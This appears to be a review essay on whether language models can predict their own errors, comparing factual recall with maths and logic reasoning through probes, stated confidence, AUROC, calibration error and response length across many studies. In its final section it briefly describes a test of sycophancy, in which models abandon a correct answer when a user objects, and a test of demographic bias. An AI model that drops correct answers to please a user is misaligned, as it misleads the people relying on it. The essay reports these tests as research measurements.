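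*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal appear to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for known entities suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it apologises and says it has no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the known-entity features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

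If doubt is the default, a model doesn't have to detect that a fact is missing, because the doubt remains unless something familiar suppresses it. The same mechanism seems unlikely to catch a faulty argument, since a model can make a mistake on a problem that contains nothing unfamiliar, such as the GSM8K problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the self-knowledge they found may be specific to factual recall.

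The account of Claude is also incomplete. The Anthropic researchers got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to push the features well beyond their usual strength to change the answers.

### Familiar subjects and wrong facts

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The direction from trivia can fail similarly. Cencerrado and colleagues found that one of the highest scores among one Mistral model's errors was on a question about the author A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882.

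Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and correctness separately. Brzezinka asked four Polish models to describe 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Probes distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. Predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly was much harder. Among the comparisons with enough correct and incorrect descriptions, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and some of these values were no better than the same method achieved on shuffled labels. With only 42 famous athletes, even the 0.93 is only suggestive.

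A familiarity signal should therefore help most with subjects the model has stored little or nothing about. AA-Omniscience, the test of obscure facts that made up much of the recall evidence in the 38-task study, probably contains many questions about such subjects. Recall's advantage over reasoning may be smaller when the subject is well known and the model has only one detail wrong.

The signal also has to reach the model's self-report, and in these smaller models it often did not. Brzezinka's models gave 2,520 answers, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, but refused only twice and hedged once. When Ferrando and colleagues asked a Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and strengthening the known-entity feature shifted that answer only slightly.

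In the table above, stated confidence on TriviaQA averages 0.57, although the activations support 0.78. Newer and larger models seem to do better, since the confidence ratings Meyer and colleagues collected on trivia exceeded 0.9. But those models rated their confidence after answering, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Memory that differs from model to model

A probe can predict a model's failures without reflecting anything private to that model, because some questions are hard for every model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting one model's errors from another model's activations. Over full test sets, the other model's activations usually did about as well as the model's own. But pairs of the three models they compared, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions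 and 75% of the maths problems. A signal of one model's success would therefore usually predict the other's as well.

The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On all three factual sets, each model's own activations now predicted its errors better than other models' activations did. On maths, a model's own activations had no advantage, and on one set of school word problems the other models' activations did better.

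This suggests that success at recall depends partly on what a particular model happened to store, while success at maths depends more on features of the problem that any similar model can detect. However, the model-specific part is small. After a fourth, larger model was added to the comparison, the advantage on facts for the original three models was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. This is much smaller than the 0.134 gap between retrieval and commonsense reasoning in the 38-task study.

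### Chance between the question and the answer

Recall might also be easier to predict because less can happen between the question and the answer. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Even a perfect report made before an attempt can only rank the questions by their probability of success, which limits the maximum AUROC.

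Suppose a model attempts 200 problems, with a 0.9 probability of solving each problem in the easier half and a 0.6 probability for each in the harder half. On average, it gets 90 + 60 = 150 right and 10 + 40 = 50 wrong, which makes 7,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. An ideal pre-answer report gives every problem in the easier half the same high rating and every problem in the harder half the same lower one. The right answer has the higher rating in 90 × 40 = 3,600 pairs, and the ratings tie in 90 × 10 + 60 × 40 = 3,300. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 5,250/7,500, or 0.70, which is the best any pre-answer report could do.

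For two groups of equal size with success probabilities $p_1 > p_2$, the general formula is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2} + \frac{1-p_2}{(1-p_1)+(1-p_2)}\right).$$

If the model answers factual questions correctly with probability 0.98 when it has stored the fact and 0.02 when it hasn't, the limit is 0.98.

The limit on AUROC depends on how far apart the success probabilities are, and reasoning tasks can also have a wide spread. A maths test with success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 would allow an AUROC of up to 0.93. A wide spread also helps a predictor that only gauges difficulty. That may be why the trivia direction did well on bare arithmetic, which ranged from 5 plus 2 to products of three-digit numbers.

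Whether recall is really closer to all-or-nothing is uncertain, because few studies have put the same factual questions to a model many times. Brzezinka took five answers for each famous athlete and graded them leniently. These are the numbers of athletes with each result:

| Model size | All five right | Three or four right | At most two right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6 | 13 | 23 |
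| 4.5 billion | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| 7 billion | 24 | 10 | 8 |
| 11 billion | 33 | 8 | 1 |

Many results fall in the middle, especially for the 4.5-billion-parameter model. But each answer was a sentence that could contain several claims, so a model might have recalled an athlete's sport every time and changed only the medals it listed.

A model can also succeed almost every time on some reasoning problems and fail almost every time on others. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) gave ChatGPT repeated attempts at a physics test. Compared with a sample of students, ChatGPT had more questions with under 20% correct answers and more with over 70%. The student figures combine people of different ability, which may pull them towards the middle, and the model is now obsolete. Even so, the contrast between chances of success of 0.9 or 0.6 for problems and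 0.98 or 0.02 for facts is an assumption, and these studies give it little support.

Chance also can't fully explain why the main results favour recall. Cencerrado and colleagues removed randomness from the choice of tokens, so each question had one fixed outcome, and GSM8K was still hard to predict. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected reports after the model had answered, when the outcome was already settled, so an ideal rater could have checked each answer and reached an AUROC of 1. Chance limits how well post-answer reports predict failure only if the model learns little from looking at its own answer, and in maths, models often learn a good deal from the finished work.

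There is better evidence that a model's success is harder to predict when it reasons for longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of an open OpenAI model from low to high, its accuracy in maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a pre-answer probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, so part of the drop occurred because the first probe was too simple.

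### One bad step among many

A long argument can also be wrong while showing little overall sign of the error. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps, each with a 0.99 probability of being right, independently of the others. The whole solution is then right with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. That probability falls to about 67% with forty steps and 37% with a hundred.

In the twenty-step case, about nine in ten of the failed solutions contain exactly one bad step. If the model rates a solution by how sound it seems overall, it will rate failed solutions much like correct ones. The model could state 82% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, yet have an AUROC of 0.5.

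Checking each step helps, but false alarms accumulate over a long solution. Suppose the model flags 80% of bad steps and 5% of good ones. On a one-step question, a rating that records only whether any step was flagged has an AUROC of (1 + 0.80 − 0.05)/2, or about 0.88. A correct twenty-step solution has at least one step flagged with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If one of the twenty steps is bad, that probability is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.95^{19}$, or 92%. The AUROC falls to 0.64, although the model is just as good at judging each step. Using the number of flags as the rating raises it only to about 0.70.

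These rates are invented, and real reasoning is less uniform. Some steps are much harder than others, and an early misreading can invalidate every step after it, which might make the failure easier to spot. Models can also go back and correct a mistake, so a bad step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

The calculation fits one result from Cencerrado and colleagues. Among the factual datasets, their direction was weakest on Olympic medals, where they say the questions require several retrieval steps. If errors in a chain of steps make reasoning failures harder to predict, they should also make failures harder to predict on factual questions that need several steps.

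*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) offers some evidence that a faulty argument leaves a trace inside the model that doesn't show in its output. The study compared ways of picking the correct answer from several candidates. On reasoning questions, the model's own probability for each candidate was the weakest guide on average. It scored 18 points below the best method, which used changes in the activations during the computation. On factual questions, the model's own probabilities did better. However, the comparison on reasoning favours the other methods, because the researchers had trained them on reasoning questions.

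If the difficulty is summing up many steps in one number, asking the model to rate each step should help. But when Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 mini, it worked no better than asking for four guesses, so any benefit may not have come from finding the faulty step.

### The comparison with people

Psychologists found a similar difference in people. In *Feeling of Knowing in Memory and Problem Solving* (1986), Janet Metcalfe asked people to rate how likely they were to recognise the answers to trivia questions they had failed to answer. The ratings predicted how well they did on a later multiple-choice test. People also rated their chances of solving insight problems, puzzles whose solutions tend to come suddenly, but those ratings did not predict which problems they would solve.

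Metcalfe's ratings resemble pre-answer reports, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well people judge a finished argument. Insight problems are also a special kind of reasoning problem, because someone stuck on a riddle often can't see what steps remain, even roughly, as they could when working through a train timetable.

People can judge their finished reasoning fairly well. *Comparing Mental Effort, Difficulty, and Confidence Appraisals in Problem-Solving* (Hoch, Sidi and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments, one with verbal logic problems and two with non-verbal reasoning tasks. After each problem, some participants rated their effort, others the problem's difficulty and others their confidence. All three ratings predicted success well, but confidence and difficulty predicted it better than effort did. The experiments had no memory task, so they can't show whether reasoning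 was harder to judge than recall.

The language models in the 38-task study showed the opposite pattern on reasoning tasks. Effort usually predicted failure better than confidence did, probably in part because the models overused the top of the confidence scale.

Human and model self-assessment are more alike in how they go wrong. Hoch and colleagues explain that, in psychology's standard view, people have no direct access to what they know and infer it from cues such as familiarity and ease. They describe an experiment in which Kelley and Lindsay showed people a list of words before a general knowledge test. Some of the words were related to a question but were not its answer. People tended to trust answers that came to mind quickly, even on questions where the list had misled them. Claude's mistake about Karpathy looks similar, since a familiar name suppressed doubt about a fact the model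 did not have.

The gap between recall and reasoning also appears in humans, who are very different from language models, so it is plausible that the gap comes partly from the tasks themselves. But the human results don't establish what causes it in models. Models learn from human writing, in which people admit to forgetting a name more readily than to a flaw in their own argument, and a model's ratings could follow the same pattern through imitation alone.

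## The case that reasoning failures are easier to predict after the work is done

The opposing view is that reasoning failures are easier to predict after the work is done, because the model can then use that work to rate its answer. Finished work contains evidence such as dead ends, failed checks and revisions, while a recalled fact, like a president's name, comes with little else to check. For example, if a train leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes 119 minutes, a model that wrongly calculates an 11:29 arrival can subtract the 119 minutes, get 9:30 instead of 9:40, and lower its confidence.

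How much a check helps depends on how often wrong solutions fail it. Suppose 95% of correct solutions pass, but only 40% of wrong ones. A rating based only on whether the solution passes has an AUROC of (1 + 0.95 − 0.40)/2, or about 0.78, even if the model could not predict beforehand which problems it would solve. If 90% of wrong solutions pass, perhaps because the model repeats its mistake while checking, the AUROC is only about 0.53.

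The 38-task study may have left little room for such evidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues required models to answer first and give their ratings right after, so the models couldn't write out their working, although some may have reasoned privately. Several studies that let models work before answering have found reasoning failures easier to predict than recall failures, the opposite of the 38-task result.

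### Confidence before and after an answer

In *Beyond Calibration*, published in October 2026, Sahil Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 500 maths problems from Mathematics Stack Exchange, and 400 logic puzzles. For every question, the models gave a self-report before answering, reasoned step by step to an answer, and then gave a second self-report.

| Model | Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
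|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| | Maths | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| | Logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| | Maths | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| | Logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

For both models, confidence reported after answering had its highest AUROC on maths. GPT-5.4's AUROC was 0.145 higher on maths than on trivia, well beyond sampling error, and it was also higher on logic than on trivia, though by less. The evidence from Claude is weaker. Its lead on maths was 0.088, with a margin of error of roughly 0.10, and its AUROC was no higher on logic than on trivia.

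The gains from answering fit the theory less well than the final order does. If the work supplies the evidence, AUROC should rise much more on maths and logic than on trivia. That happened in one case out of four, when Claude's AUROC on maths rose from chance to 0.791. GPT-5.4 gained 0.032 on maths and 0.011 on logic, but 0.039 on trivia. Its AUROC was already 0.152 higher on maths than on trivia before it answered, so the gap after answering can't come mainly from inspecting the work. The gap probably comes from the questions themselves, for instance from how widely they vary in difficulty.

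Kale also limited answers to 450 tokens, which is short for a hard maths problem. A solution cut off before its conclusion would normally count as wrong. Some failures may therefore have been easy to predict because the solution was visibly incomplete, without the model detecting any flaw in the reasoning.

Both models were better calibrated on recall than on reasoning. After answering, Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.077 on trivia and 0.108 on maths, and GPT-5.4's was 0.194 on trivia and 0.315 on maths. GPT-5.4's ratings are more useful on maths for ranking which answers to check, but the percentages themselves are less accurate there.

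Kale then had two people sort 200 wrong answers by cause. Answers with invented facts or misused theorems had the highest average confidence, 84% before answering and 76% after. Answers with flawed reasoning had the lowest, and answers where the model lacked the knowledge fell in between. This pattern fits the view that faulty reasoning lowers a model's confidence and false recall does not, but the categories were themselves partly defined by confidence. The first group required the model to have *confidently* produced something false, and hedging between alternatives was one of the signs of missing knowledge. Misused theorems also occur in reasoning problems, so the first group isn't limited to recall failures.

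### A wider set of models and questions

Kale had published a larger comparison, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, in July. It tested the same two closed models and five open ones on three datasets each for recall, maths and logic. To keep differences in accuracy from distorting the scores, Kale chose the samples so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set.

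The July paper probably shares its results for the closed models with the October paper, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Of its 24 figures for these models, 22 match the October figures after rounding, although the October paper describes one dataset per domain and no balancing. Different samples would be unlikely to agree that closely. The only mismatch that matters is in Claude's calibration on logic after it answered. In the October paper it got much worse, with ECE rising from 0.341 to 0.472, but in the July paper it improved, with ECE falling from 0.34 to 0.27. In both papers, Claude's AUROC on logic fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

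The results for the open models are new, and they favour recall. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence before and after answering.

| Model | Recall | Maths | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3 7B | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.57 → 0.59 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
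| Qwen3 32B | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.63 |

After answering, AUROC is highest on recall in four of the five models, and in the fifth, Mistral, recall trails by only 0.01. The average gain from answering was also largest on recall, at 0.05, compared with 0.04 for logic and 0.03 for maths. The differences within any one model are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, but the pattern is fairly consistent across models.

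Perhaps only stronger models can make use of their own working. The open models also had to give their rating in at most 32 tokens, too few to review the solution first. Either way, the advantage for reasoning in Kale's work comes from two closed models, and mostly from their results on maths.

### Models trained to reason

The idea that reasoning improves self-assessment dates to 2025, when developers had begun training models to write long chains of reasoning before answering. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan et al., 2025) compared such models with ordinary chat models of the same size. Every model reasoned step by step, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The reasoning questions included logic puzzles and 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. SimpleQA and FreshQA tested factual knowledge.

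| Model | Training | AIME | Logic puzzles | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary chat model | 0.695 | 0.556 | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitates written reasoning | 0.813 | 0.777 | 0.611 | 0.769 |
| Skywork-32B | Also rewarded for results | 0.928 | 0.876 | 0.615 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary chat model | 0.798 | 0.696 | 0.695 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewarded for results | 0.942 | 0.908 | 0.705 | 0.767 |

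The best evidence for the reversal is that DeepSeek-R1's confidence almost perfectly separated right from wrong answers on the contest problems, with an AUROC of 0.942, but reached only 0.705 on SimpleQA. The training seems to account for much of the difference. Skywork's AUROC was 0.233 higher than the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model's on AIME, but no higher on SimpleQA.

Both the contest and factual tests give reason to discount the gap somewhat. The researchers ran the 60 contest problems five times each, so the AIME figures depend on few distinct questions, and those questions range from fairly easy to very hard. On the factual tests, they scored only the questions a model attempted. This leaves out failures that were easy to catch, because declining to answer is a warning. The omission mostly affects the ordinary models, since Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 factual questions and Skywork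 only 63.

That drop is also a drawback of the training. The smaller reasoning models answered many questions that their ordinary counterparts had declined, but got fewer than 4% right. Zeng and colleagues conclude that these models had become less aware of the limits of their knowledge.

Not every kind of reasoning became predictable. On SuperGPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from 285 graduate subjects, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.657, lower than on either factual test. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found similarly mixed results in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. Their version of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 0.782 on TriviaQA. On two multiple-choice tests, it scored 0.842 and 0.677 on the maths questions, and 0.654 and 0.537 on the other subjects. The low scores outside maths suggest that finishing the work does not always leave good evidence for predicting failures.

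Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions on six sets of questions. They report that the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. Two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical figures in every column, which looks like a copying error. The conclusion still holds if one of them is dropped, since the reasoning model did better in 27 of the remaining 30 comparisons.

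### Reasoning about facts

Yoon and colleagues also found gains on recall tasks, which weakens the claim that recall produces little evidence. On TriviaQA, every reasoning model had a higher AUROC than its ordinary version, and the accuracy of the two was usually similar. This can happen because a model can check a recalled answer against related facts, if it recalls any. In one example, the correct answer was the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, and the model settled on him from the start. Its confidence rose when it recalled that he had created the Council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles instead, and rose again after it rejected Pericles.

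To see when the improvement happens, the researchers cut off each chain of reasoning after every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. On two sets of factual questions, the reasoning models' AUROC rose steadily as the chain went on, while the ordinary models showed no such trend.

They next edited R1-Distill's chains of reasoning to find out which parts mattered. Without any reasoning, its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.782 to 0.689. When they kept the reasoning but removed the rejected alternatives and changes of mind, it fell to 0.734. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised AUROC to 0.837, but the model became more overconfident and its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.109. The alternatives a model considers therefore seem to be more useful evidence than how hesitant it sounds.

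Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, directly varied how long the same R1-Distill model reasoned about 270 factual and maths questions, by stopping it early or adding the word "Wait" to keep it going. With almost no reasoning, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.66 on facts and 0.59 on maths. With about 220 tokens, it was 0.84 on facts and 0.73 on maths, so recall gained slightly more. Accuracy on facts rose only from 51% to 53%, so on those questions the extra reasoning mainly improved the model's judgement of its answers.

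Yoon and colleagues also used "Wait" to extend reasoning past its natural end, but found no reliable improvement. Most of the alternatives worth considering probably come up in the first few hundred tokens.

Cencerrado and colleagues found information about success on trivia in models' activations before the models answered, so models probably hold some hidden estimate of their own reliability and report it badly unless they write first. Podolak and Verma conclude instead that the model has no such estimate and has to produce the evidence by writing. They gave the reasoning to a second model, which had to predict the first model's final answer. The second model's uncertainty identified wrong answers nearly as well as the first model's own confidence did (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851), but this shows only that the written reasoning is enough to support a good rating.

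*CALIBER* gives a cleaner comparison of timing. It trained models of two sizes to match their stated confidence to their success rate over several attempts at each question. One version stated its confidence before reasoning and the other after answering. In the 7-billion-parameter model, waiting until after the answer raised AUROC from 0.681 to 0.793 on maths and from 0.606 to 0.840 on TriviaQA. In the larger model, AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.787 on maths and from 0.495 to 0.868 on TriviaQA, but part of that gap reflects a failure to train the early version, whose ratings were near chance even on the maths it had trained on. In both sizes, the answer and the reasoning behind it helped more on recall than on maths, even though all the training questions were maths.

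### Surer of a wrong answer

The fall in Claude's AUROC on logic shows the risk of asking a model for a self-report after it has done the work. Kale suggests that long reasoning can produce false certainty, and other studies have found similar effects. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a finding by Fu and colleagues that step-by-step reasoning raises a model's confidence more when its answer is wrong than when it is right.

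Althoubi's own experiment isolates the effect of reasoning unusually well because it tests the same models with and without it. Althoubi gave two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, five sets of problems in both modes, with eight attempts at each problem. The models made fewer errors with reasoning, but two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the larger one. It rose on the other four sets too.

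If a model keeps arriving at the same wrong answer, its checks will agree with that answer, as in the earlier calculation where 90% of wrong solutions passed. Althoubi found a related sign in the smaller model's token probabilities. In a predictor that combined six signals, a high probability for the final answer raised the predicted chance that the answer was correct when reasoning was off and lowered it when reasoning was on. The reasoning may commit the model to an answer so firmly before it writes it that the probability mostly measures that commitment.

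Stated confidence seems to have a similar weakness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four non-reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in phrases. Later they saw each answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC. The same pattern held for four reasoning models, which also saw their earlier reasoning before choosing. If a rating partly measures how ready a model is to stand by its answer, a persuasive but faulty argument could raise the rating as much as a sound one.

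### The length of the reasoning

Some evidence in finished work needs no self-report, and the simplest is the number of tokens the model wrote. This count is an outside measure of effort, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked their models to rate. Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning on science questions went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. The model's confidence ratings therefore reflected some of its difficulty with the questions.

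Althoubi measured how well response length alone predicts failure, treating shorter ones as more likely to be correct. Across eight open models, the AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on maths problems with free-form answers, as good as the best stated confidence in any of these studies. On multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 0.521 to 0.798.

Researchers disagree about whether response length is informative only in models trained to reason. Devic and colleagues, whose work Althoubi discusses, found that length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for models without that training, and they attributed the difference to the training. Althoubi found no such difference on MATH-500, where reasoning and non-reasoning models averaged 0.872 and 0.878. Althoubi argues that the results differ because Devic and colleagues tested models largely on knowledge and multiple-choice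 questions, on which responses vary little in length.

How strongly a response's length is linked to failure also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% among moderately short answers and fell to 44% in the longest group. QwQ's accuracy declined much less, and unusual length was not a sign of failure in Qwen3. Both models routinely write long answers.

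Hesitant wording is less useful for predicting failure than one might expect. In Qwen3 8B, Althoubi found that counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 after a correction for length, since long responses contain more of these words. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of 15,282 chains of reasoning from 15 models, found that training models to reason makes them express uncertainty more often, but that these expressions often don't predict whether the answer is correct.

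Wrong solutions can differ from correct ones in more than length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that, after correcting for length, hedging was still denser in wrong answers on one of two sets of reasoning tasks. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), wrong solutions contained more repeated calculations and self-contradictions than correct ones of the same length. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracked the uncertainty in a model's token probabilities through each solution and found that the way it changed strongly predicted correctness in maths and logic. The work therefore contains evidence of failure, and the single confidence estimate a model gives at the end may not capture all of it.

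The link between longer reasoning and wrong answers also appears outside reasoning tasks. *U-Space* (2026) compared right and wrong answers on four tests, including TriviaQA, which tests recall. On every test, the median length of reasoning for wrong answers was between 1.33 and 4.79 times that for right answers, although the two groups overlapped heavily.

The wide range of difficulty among the maths problems can also explain the high figures. Harder problems take longer to work through and more often end in a wrong answer, so length can predict failure across a mixed set of problems without revealing anything about a particular solution. Althoubi attributes the strong results on competition maths to this range. In all eight models, length was less informative on the other four sets of problems, by between 0.079 and 0.220 AUROC. To the extent that length only reflects how hard a problem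 is, the same information might have been available from the question before the model started.

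## The case that self-reports track how hard a question looks

Response length may predict failure only because hard problems need longer responses, and self-reports may predict it only because they track how hard a question looks. On this third view, a model's rating is mostly a general estimate of difficulty, learned from text in which people treat some kinds of question as easy and others as hard. The estimate predicts failure in both recall and reasoning when the difficulty is apparent from the question, such as one about a minor botanist's birthplace or a mathematics olympiad problem. It doesn't help predict which questions the model will fail when they all look alike, as in a set of school word problems of which the model gets a tenth wrong.

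This view could explain why studies disagree about recall and reasoning, because a test that mixes obviously easy and obviously hard questions should give a high AUROC on either kind of task. Researchers can test the view by comparing how well a model's ratings predict its own failures and those of other models. If the ratings contain little information about the particular model that gives them, they should predict both about equally well.

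### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared the self-reports of 20 models on six sets of questions. Before answering each question, a model reported only yes or no on whether it could answer correctly. Five of the sets covered academic subjects, law, scientific programming and two levels of mathematics. The sixth, SQuAD, normally comes with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers, but the researchers removed the passages, which made it a recall task.

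Two models can agree about which questions are hard and still give different answers, because one is more cautious. To separate agreement from caution, the researchers treated each yes or no as the result of comparing a hidden signal with a cutoff:

$$\text{model } i \text{ says yes} \iff Z_i > \tau_i .$$

Here $Z_i$ is how easy the question seems to model $i$, and $\tau_i$ is that model's cutoff. Tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ agree for each pair of models, regardless of their cutoffs. On SQuAD, a single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' signals. When two models disagreed, the more cautious one had usually said no. The two maths sets showed no single shared scale, but the method's assumptions failed there, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

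An earlier write-up of the project, Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, reports an experiment on the shared scale. The researchers found a direction in the activations of a small model, Mistral-7B, that separated its yes answers from its no answers. By adjusting the strength of that direction, they could reproduce roughly 80% of the answers from each of 19 other models. The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two models that each say yes to 90% of questions at random would agree 82% of the time.

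The shared scale follows real difficulty only loosely. On SQuAD, questions' positions on it correlated at 0.59 with their positions on a similar scale built from the models' actual results. Among questions that some models got right and others got wrong, the correlation was 0.23. On MATH, the easier maths set, the same restriction lowered it from 0.21 to zero. Some of this drop is inevitable, because removing the easiest and hardest questions from any test lowers correlations, but those are also the questions where a warning is least needed.

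Moran and Whiting then tested directly for self-knowledge by checking whether a model that said yes to a question did better on it than a model that said no. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 if the more confident model does no better and 1 if it always does better. Tau averaged 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.072 on MATH across pairs of models. Even these small values can overstate self-knowledge, because a weak model that always says no will seem self-aware when compared with a strong one that always says yes. When they compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every set except MATH.

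The exception on MATH came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked only whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it went. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. But the source of a rating's information doesn't matter for predicting failures, and this result supports the idea that a model rates its answers better after working through the problem.

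Finally, they took a representative model for each set, asked it the yes-or-no question 20 times, and used its share of yes answers as a confidence rating. They compared this rating with the share of all models that said yes, and with a simple classifier that used crude features of the question's wording, such as its length. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for the representative model's errors.

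| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | All models' confidence | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 |
| Olympiad maths | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 |
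| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 |

The group predicted a model's errors better than the model itself did in six of the seven cases. This doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because averaging many ratings removes noise that a single model's rating still contains. The last column shows that crude features of the wording did at least as well as the model's own confidence on law, academic subjects and MATH, which supports the third view. On SQuAD those features were almost useless, so whatever the models share there must be subtler than length or vocabulary, perhaps a sense of which subjects are obscure.

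All these results concern coarse answers given before the attempt. They are of little use for judging the ten-point ratings given after answering, which were the main evidence in the 38-task study.

### Whether a model's predictions fit itself best

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests. They tested three of the models both with and without reasoning. Each test had several conditions. The sycophancy test, for instance, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, with a different academic subject for each condition. The model predicted its rate for each condition, and its score was the correlation between the predicted and actual rates.

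When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the same models' answers had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35, though averaging also helps by cancelling noise.

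A fairer comparison matches a model's predictions with the behaviour of one model at a time, either itself or another. If models had special knowledge of themselves, their predictions should fit their own behaviour best. Predictions that varied had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

Only one of the nine tests was about getting answers right. It asked models to predict their accuracy on subjects from MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Cacioli used. With the exact questions in view, they scored 0.43, compared with 0.40 when asked about AI agents in general. The other models' actual accuracy was a much better predictor of a model's results, at 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy across subjects was specific to one model, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. The test scored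 how well models ranked whole subjects, and a model that is poor at this might still be good at spotting its own error on a single question.

The result is more informative where models differ. In a test of demographic bias, much of the variation was specific to each model, yet asking about the model itself and asking about AI agents in general both gave 0.26. This supports the view that self-descriptions are generic, but the test concerned conduct, which may require a different kind of self-knowledge from judging an answer.

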